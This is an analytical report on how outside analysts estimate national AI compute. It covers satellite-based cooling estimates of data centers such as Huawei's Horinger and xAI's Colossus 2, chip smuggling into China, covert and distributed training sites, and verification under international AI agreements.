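Analysts date the construction by comparing images taken over months or years. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, at ten meters per pixel, but they are frequent and good enough to show when crews clear the land and put up buildings. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to install racks and networks. If the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then, its analysts wait until they see it before they count the data center as running.

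Satellite images can also correct the owner's account. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100-megawatt (MW) data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement confirmed this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seemed to be only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its original plan to open by the third quarter of 2025 was unrealistic, and it later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

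### From fans to chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that his team concentrates on cooling because it often has little other information about a site's power.

This step needs sharper images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. The analysts first identify the type of cooling. They then count the units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space that a unit takes up. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the amount of heat that each unit can remove. Two formulas then give the power:

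IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that cooling units also remove from lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

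One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Under the model, their combined cooling capacity is 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be about 175 to 210 MW.

The next formula converts power into chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

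The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside those servers. For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined multiplier of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power.

The type of chip is rarely visible. The analysts usually infer it from their estimates of which chips the owner had bought about three months before the building opened. Once they have a type, they can express the total in H100-equivalents (H100e):

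Performance = chip quantity × peak 8-bit operations per second for each chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a theoretical maximum that does not reflect how well the owner's software uses the chips.

When the owner discloses the number of chips, the calculation can start from that number instead. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, disclosed such figures when it filed to go public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the filing described the first cluster at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee, as having about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took the 210 MW to mean server power and multiplied it by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power. At about 2.5 H100e per processor, the cluster comes to 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI trusts estimates based on chip counts more than those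 based on cooling, but chip counts are harder to get.

### Horinger, building by building

Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest data centers in China by AI computing capacity, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The paper condenses Epoch AI's full report on the site, published on November 6, 2026.

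The campus has three zones, West, South and North, with nearly identical three-story buildings, so floor space alone doesn't show which ones hold AI chips. The buildings in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers than the others, and one has no visible cooling. Modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. This left four buildings that looked complete and had dense cooling equipment. Using the cooling model, they estimated the combined IT power of these buildings at 286 MW.

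That is the most the four buildings could support, and their racks may not be full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) therefore multiplies capacity by about 76 percent, the reported rack occupancy for the whole Horinger New Area. The result is 216 MW for the four buildings and 170 MW for the three that were running by August 2026.

| Building | Running since | Evidence | IT power | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
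| 1 (West) | June 2025 | Complete; fans turning; water vapor over the cooling towers in March 2026 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | Complete; fans turning; cars parked in front | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | Complete; fans turning | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (estimate) | Local government announced a completion filing in September | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e |

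The turning fans are the most direct of these signs. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan leaves colored ghost images in the picture. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but no vapor rose above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI did not yet count it. The table gives the date of the first image in which the analysts saw enough evidence, so a building may have started some weeks earlier.

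Epoch AI took several inputs from public statements, including the occupancy rate, the completion filing and Huawei documents indicating that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. The performance figure for Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, about 0.76 H100e, is also based on Huawei's disclosures. The occupancy rate affects the estimate considerably, but it is an average for a whole district. If the racks in the three running buildings were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100e instead of 81,000.

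The number and type of chips came from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. On this basis, the first building has a mix of 910C and older 910B chips, and the others have only 910Cs. The three running buildings would hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or roughly 1,500 watts of IT power per chip. The 910Cs account for nearly all of the 81,000 H100e.

Cottier and Bye checked whether Huawei could have supplied that many chips. They estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of them. This makes the figure for Horinger plausible, but that figure and the check rely on the same sales data, so an error in the data could affect both.

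The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, but even its top is far below the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, which had about 1.1 million H100e. Horinger had around 7 percent as much, and would have had 13 percent at the top of the interval.

Horinger is much closer to Colossus 2 in power than in compute, with 170 MW against 946 MW, or 18 percent. The difference comes from the chips, since each megawatt supports about 1,200 H100e at Colossus 2 and fewer than 500 at Horinger. An analyst who compared the two sites by electricity alone would overestimate Huawei's compute by a factor of about two and a half.

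Horinger is also growing fairly slowly. Only one new building was under construction in August 2026. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100e. According to one unconfirmed report, the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

### How accurate the estimates are

The best test of an outside estimate is a site where the true figure later becomes available. At Omaha, a permit gave the cooling towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By standard industry conversions, this is about 212 MW, close to the model's estimate of 210.5 MW. Epoch AI has true cooling capacities for only two sites, and reports that its estimates were nearly perfect for both. The Omaha permit confirms that the analysts read the equipment correctly, but it doesn't give the number of chips in the building.

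For other sites, Epoch AI compares the cooling model with less certain references, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of these values. Its errors were larger before the analysts adjusted it, partly to fit the reference data, so this range probably overstates its accuracy somewhat. Further analysis suggested that 80 percent of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The same cooling unit can run at different settings, so estimates based on product specifications could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

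Analysts can improve an estimate by checking it against others. Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power for the data center in Abilene, Texas, that the cloud company Oracle runs for OpenAI. Some come from published figures and others from Epoch's own models of cooling and chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Air quality permits can provide another check because they list the number and size of the backup generators. Owners often buy enough generators to power the whole site, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup than that, so an estimate based on generators can be too low.

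Under the formula that converts a compute advantage into months, an error of a factor of 1.4 changes the estimated lead by one and a half to two and a half months. Errors at individual sites should partly cancel out across a country, since some estimates will be too high and others too low. A wrong assumption about chip type or rack occupancy would not cancel out, because it would skew the estimates for many sites in the same direction.

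Old images can cause larger errors than the cooling model. Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 grew from 278,000 H100e in January 2026 to 1,112,000 in June, so an analyst using a five-month-old image would have underestimated it by a factor of four. New images are fairly cheap for anyone with a serious interest. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, while Horinger's buildings and equipment cost an estimated $6.4 billion. In rainy regions, however, cloud cover can delay a new image for a long time.

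### Misread and missing cooling equipment

The worst error that Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying equipment. At Fairwater, a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook large fans for evaporative cooling towers. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which need a different model. The analysts caught the mistake because their model returned 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might have believed an estimate that was only twice the true figure.

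A standard data center run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside to count. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so estimates have to rely on other evidence, such as permits or company statements. That may be good enough in the United States, but the margin of error would be much wider for a similar building in a country where neither is published. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space.

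Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking compute because they reveal little about the number, type or power consumption of the chips. A study from the Federation of American Scientists disagrees, concluding that images are good enough to estimate capacity broadly and to check what owners announce. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so it is not a fully independent endorsement of the method. According to the study, Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

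The Horinger images gave a usable figure for power, which Heim and Pilz might not have expected. But they were right that images alone would not produce a chip count, since the chip type came from sales data and the occupancy from a published rate.

### The dispute over Colossus 2

In January 2026, an outside estimate publicly contradicted a cluster owner's claim. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported on January 18 that Musk had announced the launch of Colossus 2 as the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster and expected it to reach 1.5 GW by April.

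Epoch AI responded the next day with a satellite image. By its count, the site had only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, roughly a third of what Musk's figure required, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW by May.

Later evidence supports Epoch AI. An image from January 13 shows one array of condensers almost complete and two more under construction. By early April the first array was working, and Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 490 MW. It matched this to a second cluster in SpaceX's filing, with 110,000 processors and 220 MW. By mid-June the estimate was 946 MW of IT power, which puts the whole facility well over 1 GW. The site therefore passed 1 GW between April and June. Musk may have been referring to the cluster's planned size, but in January the site did not have enough cooling equipment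 to run at 1 GW.

The filing is a good check on the cooling estimates because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in such a document. It is a weaker check on the dates because Epoch AI itself matched the clusters to the images. For June, the filing implied about 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimated about 850 MW from cooling and about 900 MW from its count of gas turbines, both within roughly 10 percent of the filing's figures. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, put the generating capacity for Colossus 2 at about 1,300 MW in May, which fits a site of that size.

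Other analysts had reached a similar figure for the first cluster. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reports the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that the site had about 200 MW of cooling within six months of the start of work, enough for about 110,000 GB200 processors. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September 2025 and also arrived at 200 MW. The processor figure is weaker confirmation, because Musk had already posted about the site's chips and Epoch AI used his posts in its own count.

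Epoch AI's forecasts have been less reliable than its observations. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published two months before the dispute, predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW in February. That prediction was too optimistic by a few months, though less so than Musk's. It also forecast the first phase of Fairwater for March 2026, and that phase was running by mid-April. Images show what a builder has finished, but a forecast also depends on the builder keeping to its schedule.

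### Seeing capacity and seeing its use

In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the compute at Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site at 276,000 H100e, more than three times as much as Horinger. SpaceX still owned the chips, and the deal required no changes to the roof. An analyst who relied on photographs would therefore have kept attributing the whole site to Musk's own models, even though one of his main AI competitors was using it. Colossus 2 now has at least three users: SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools.

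Deals like these are often secret. AI developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much of it they use. The problem is greater in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100e, about 50% more than Horinger. But it describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

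This uncertainty is tolerable when estimating a country's total compute, as long as the users are in that country. It matters much more when judging the country's best model, because chips pooled by one developer could look the same from above as chips divided among a dozen.

Images also can't show which model a data center is being used for, or whether it is training a model or serving customers, since the same chips can do both. Epoch AI notes that developers may use the data centers in its database for experiments, training or deployment, and that neighboring buildings may or may not be networked together. Most of what outsiders know about a site's purpose comes from its owner. VNET, for example, has described the Ulanqab campus as oriented toward large language models and handling training-related requests.

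Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a data center has started running, but drones have to fly close to the site, which is rarely possible in a rival's territory. Satellites could take thermal images from a distance. The Federation of American Scientists proposes this as a subject for future research, because the walls and roofs of data halls, the chillers and the substations all give off heat that a sensor might detect. It cites HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across, but it did not test the idea on a data center.

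The most likely benefit of measuring heat would be a better estimate of how much of a site is in use. Ordinary images show the number of fans but not their speed, and a half-empty hall can have the same equipment on its roof as a full one. At Horinger, a reliable heat measurement could replace the district-wide occupancy rate. Measuring heat would also make it harder for a state to exaggerate its strength by building halls and cooling equipment for chips it doesn't have.

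Heat is a much poorer guide to what the chips are doing. A hall at full load gives off about the same heat whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Measurements over several weeks might offer a hint, since customer demand rises and falls with the time of day while a long training run can continue through the night. But owners have a good commercial reason to use otherwise idle chips for training or experiments during quiet hours, which would blur the pattern.

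## Looking for compute that imagery misses

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database of large data centers covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, has looked mainly at the United States, and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of compute, but as a small institute, it has little reason to track them down one by one.

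Sales data can show who owns a chip even when its location is unknown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used older Epoch AI data, from when the database covered only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Sales data still linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

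States can also use sources that aren't available to the makers of a public database, such as informants and intercepted communications. Covert compute, meaning AI chips whose location, owner or use a rival state does not know, is therefore a much smaller category than compute Epoch AI has not located. It is also harder to measure, because the people who know about it try not to leave evidence.

### Smuggled chips

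The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers usually have a company outside China buy the chips and pass them on. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) lists cases such as a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s and the arrest of three people in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. Most of the Chinese sellers who spoke to reporters confirmed that they used foreign shell companies and simple tricks such as false labels.

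Smuggling raises the price of chips and limits how many a buyer can get. Resale prices can be one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. Many chips arrive in small lots. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time, which is enough for a startup, but a frontier data center needs hundreds of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's compute. The estimate combines evidence about chips leaving legitimate channels abroad with evidence about chips on sale in China.

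The diversion estimate begins with allegations in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of this:

- Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. They state explicitly only that $510 million worth arrived there.
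- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites.

Epoch AI discounts these allegations because some may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales up the result to account for undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists have found 25 percent of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. It based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments.

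This detection rate drives most of the uncertainty. For illustration, if 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions reached China and investigators had found 80 percent of all smuggling, the total would be about 190,000. At 25 percent it would be 600,000, and at 10 percent 1.5 million. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input, gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

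The resale estimate uses a method that CNAS developed. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI estimates that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and that each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It multiplies the two numbers, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

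The two medians are close, but this is only somewhat reassuring because the intervals are wide enough to overlap even if one estimate were wrong by a factor of three. The estimates also share five smuggling cases, so they are not fully independent. The combined interval is narrower than either original partly because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two distributions, which makes sense only if their errors are mostly unrelated. A cautious analyst might prefer the full span of both estimates, from 180,000 to 2.3 million.

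Other estimates provide little extra confirmation. The newsletter ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 H100e, but it started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

The top of the interval for smuggled compute is 5.5 times the bottom. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power at a single photographed site are much tighter, usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. China's total compute is less uncertain than the smuggled amount, because China also had roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and domestic production. With the smuggled chips, the total is 1.5 to 2.8 million. The difference between those two totals corresponds to about three to four and a half months of lead, under the formula that converts a compute advantage into months.

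Some smuggled chips become visible again when someone installs them. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a Bloomberg investigation into projects whose developers openly named the chips in permit documents. The projects were still plans, and completing them would have required more than 14,000 black-market servers. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) uses contract awards to identify Chinese universities that buy AI hardware, including one that has supplied a design institute owned by a state defense manufacturer. These buyers hid little from their own government or public. A secret military project would be more careful, so these cases don't show how visible one would be.

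### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese developers can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting servers in other countries. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its smuggling estimate. As of April 2026, American rules generally permitted such rentals, subject to sanctions checks and limits on how customers used the chips. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China bypasses the chip controls by using foreign cloud compute, which it depends on because its own chips are weaker.

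Renting compute hides who is using it, but satellites can still photograph the data center, and the chips appear in sales records under the landlord's name. The landlord knows who pays the bills and how much compute they use, although a customer can obscure this by renting through a front company. American investigators can approach the landlord, the host government or the chip supplier. Rented capacity is therefore a poor choice for a Chinese project that needs to stay secret from the United States. It doesn't slow the project while it lasts, but the United States can find out about it fairly easily and then cut it off.

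A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule should make openly rented compute easier to count, because a license application puts the arrangement on record. But it also gives Chinese customers a stronger reason to use intermediaries or buy smuggled chips. Their total compute might fall while the share hidden from analysts rises.

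### Small, disguised and underground sites

A small data center is easier to hide than a large one because its cooling equipment looks more ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| Size of site | Power | Typical cooling | Where else the equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
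| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters, and a building that small rarely has an array of cooling towers. A facility with 100 H100e fits into a 12-meter container. In one test, software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 H100e rests on this one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

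Power records can help, because a data center draws a large, steady load. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories and cold stores. American officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States, with individual sites of up to 500 MW. There are also many more candidates at smaller sizes. By one estimate, the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A foreign intelligence service would also have to obtain the records covertly, since a state that is hiding a data center won't share them.

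All this assumes that nobody is trying to disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

The most ambitious way to hide a data center is to build it underground with its own power supply. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Some naval reactors produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could conceivably power such a site without using the grid. Methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other bunkers. But the site would also have to release about 130 MW of heat, which would be hard to do unnoticed.

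A site with 100,000 H100e would need about 83 MW of IT power at the efficiency of Colossus 2, but more than 200 MW with the Huawei chips at Horinger. Smuggled American chips are therefore much easier to hide from satellites than Chinese ones, but they leave traces in sales records and with middlemen.

People who know about a data center can reveal it even if it is buried. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists researchers, operators, hardware vendors and cooling installers among those involved. It proposes interviews, voluntary reporting programs for whistleblowers and sting operations against buyers of unmonitored chips. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add suppliers, because a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. They think inspectors would struggle to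 find a well-guarded or underwater site, but informants and records of who has held each chip could expose even small clusters.

Human sources are probably the best way to find a site that gives off few physical signals, but their value is the hardest to estimate. A whistleblower program may work well with contractors in Singapore but hardly at all with an engineer inside a closed military program.

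### Spreading one training run over many sites

A site with 10,000 H100e has about 1 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, so a frontier project that relied on hidden sites would have to link many of them. Training across so many sites would normally be too slow, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more. Newer methods need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends out a compressed summary of the changes. The sites average these changes, update their copies and continue training. For some runs, an ordinary internet connection is fast enough.

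Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled how much compute training this way would waste under a strict proposed limit, which would require any cluster larger than 16 H100e to be registered. Most of the loss comes from the copies of the model diverging as they learn from different data. This wastes about 10 percent of the compute in the most favorable cases and 85 percent in the worst. Small sites also lack the memory to hold a large model, so the project has to train a small model for longer than is efficient. The last column of the table gives the amount of ordinary, well-planned computation that would produce an equally good model.

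| Training run to match | Operations | Hidden sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent after losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 | $6 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The method works well for a model like DeepSeek-V3 but badly at the frontier. Going from the third row to the fourth costs another $1.5 billion but adds only about 10 percent to the equivalent compute.

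The larger figures are extrapolations. The biggest published run of this kind that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 percent of the estimate for GPT-5. The experiments behind the efficiency figures used at most 16 copies of a model. But most of the assumptions are pessimistic about how well the method scales, and researchers at Google and elsewhere are improving it.

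The assumption that the hidden project has about two years to finish is generous, and it is reasonable only if an international agreement has slowed everyone else down. Rahman estimates that the longest sensible training run is about four and a half months at current rates of improvement in chips, algorithms and budgets, because a longer run would lose to a rival that started later with better technology. Doing two years of computation in that time would take more than five times as many chips.

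A state could reduce the losses by using larger sites than Rahman's. But even with no losses, matching Colossus 2 would take about 110 hidden sites of 10,000 H100e each. If each site independently had a 2 percent chance of discovery, the chance that someone would find at least one would be 89 percent. Rahman points out that one site can yield evidence about the rest. People would also notice the chips' absence elsewhere, because 1.1 million H100e is more than half of China's total at the end of 2025.

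A first-rank intelligence service would therefore probably detect a frontier-scale effort spread over hidden sites before long, but it might miss a project a tenth that size. With 100,000 H100e, the smaller project would have one-eleventh of the compute of Colossus 2, and the formula puts it 11 to 17 months behind a rival that used the whole site. It could still do useful military work or adapt an existing model, but it would need some other advantage to reach the frontier.

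Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to help, since most of it is encrypted and the volumes could be too small to stand out. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but weak against states. A registry that tracks the location of every chip and inspections at short notice both work better against states, but neither is decisive alone. Such inspections have a precedent in the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed them to inspect each other's sites 18 times a year.

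### Undeclared work at known sites

A state that faces no inspections can build a data center in plain view and keep quiet about what the chips are used for, which is much simpler than hiding the site. Doing so barely limits the project's scale or speed, because it can use ordinary networks and buy equipment in bulk. The rival learns that the compute exists and roughly how much there is, but satellite images reveal very little about how the owner uses it.

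Outsiders need access to the building to check what its compute is used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on every data cable that enters or leaves a cluster. The device would record a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. This is meant to stop an owner from secretly sending the results of undisclosed work out through those cables. It can work only if the owner lets inspectors find and tap every cable, which no state is likely to allow without an agreement. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that states may see inspections as a threat to their sovereignty, and that no single method is foolproof.

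Without an agreement, intelligence services have to rely on insiders and intercepted communications. Scher and Thiergart suggest directing surveillance at AI developers, data centers and chip producers. A large training run requires many researchers and engineers to coordinate, so there is a reasonable chance that some of their messages or conversations will leak. But the owner can isolate a small team, and the run may be over before anyone outside learns its purpose.

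It is more practical for a frontier project to hide how it uses known chips than to hide the chips themselves, so an analyst who finds no secret data centers has learned very little about whether a rival is secretly training a powerful model.

### How much could stay hidden under an agreement

The AI Futures Project has modeled how much compute a state could hide while under inspection. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, recommends a deal in which the United States and China account for all their AI chips, move them into data centers that both sides can audit, and slow AI development. In a supplement, the project examines what would happen if China cheated.

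Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write part of the scenario, summarizes the result. The two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could.

The supplement's own range is slightly lower. A reader's comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes it as an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's compute, if China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of it. The median is 1.5 million H100e, more than Colossus 2 had in June 2026, but the scenario is set a few years later, when the world has far more compute.

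The hidden project progresses slowly because it has so few chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make a period of very rapid AI progress last about six times as long, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same ratio held for a second tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would take about 36 times as long.

The 1.5 million figure excludes the chance that someone discovers the project later. To raise that chance, AI Futures Project wants faster work on reliable lie detectors and on audits that can check AI work without exposing trade secrets. The long delay matters as much as the initial search because it gives inspectors and spies years to find what they missed.

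Readers of the scenario have raised several objections, which cut both ways:

- The hidden project might find a far more efficient design, perhaps one modeled on the brain, and no longer need many chips. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* is that such sudden jumps at low levels of compute have been rare.
- Chips may wear out after about five years, according to a commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement. A project that could not replace them would shrink long before the decade was over.
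- The same commenter put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent. This was a personal guess, and it applied to a different plan in which the world dismantles its chip industry.
- Another commenter argued that both governments would have an incentive to cheat, because each could gain power from a stronger AI than the deal allowed.

AI Futures Project itself remains substantially uncertain about the model, and says members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects. The estimate of more than a decade seems especially fragile because it depends on how much algorithmic progress leaks to the hidden project and on how AI research will work several years from now.

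The share of hidden chips depends heavily on the agreement. In the scenario, auditors follow new chips from the factory to licensed customers, and both governments trace old ones using records from Nvidia and other companies. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. Each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware. Friedman also notes that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, by the project's own assessment, although the scenario has them working worldwide in about three years.

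Without a deal, an analyst has to rely on estimates like the one for smuggling. In Epoch AI's figures, the median of 660,000 H100e was about 3 percent of the world's compute, so the interval runs from roughly 1 to 7 percent. That uncertainty, about a single route into China, is several times larger than all the compute the AI Futures Project expects China could hide under inspection.

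## Judging how long an algorithmic insight stays secret

Algorithmic insights are easy to hide. Unlike a data center, which needs electricity and gives off heat even if its owner disguises it, an insight can't be found with satellites or customs records. But a rival may get it from a talkative employee, work it out from a finished product, or discover it independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both the idea and its working implementation as part of an algorithmic insight. They include methods used in training and methods that make a finished model run faster or answer better, but exclude general knowledge that is already public.

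Some insights can be explained in a few sentences. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, means asking a model to write out its steps before it answers. This can make the model much better at multi-step problems without changing its weights, and anyone who hears the idea can try it within a minute. At the other extreme, a company's complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code to divide a model among thousands of chips, keep them supplied with data, and recover when some of them fail. That is too much to pass on in conversation, so a thief would have to copy files, which gives the owner some chance of noticing.

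### Applying RAND's six properties

Two well-known insights illustrate the six properties in RAND's framework. The first is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a network compare all the words in a passage at once, whereas earlier designs read them one after another. The second is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in September 2024.

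| Property | Transformer | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A few equations | Concept: one sentence. Recipe: large, with practice tasks, graders and training code |
| Access | Most people who train or run the model | Concept: every customer. Recipe: the training teams |
| Medium | Code, the structure of the weights, people's memories | The product itself, code, people's memories |
| Observability | Partial, through the model's outputs and speed | Concept: obvious on first use. Recipe: mostly hidden |
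| Transferability | Very high; it also works for images and proteins | High where a program can check the answer, less certain elsewhere |
| Shelf life | Still useful after nine years; Google published it, so its life as a secret is unknown | Still useful, but rivals had their own versions within months |

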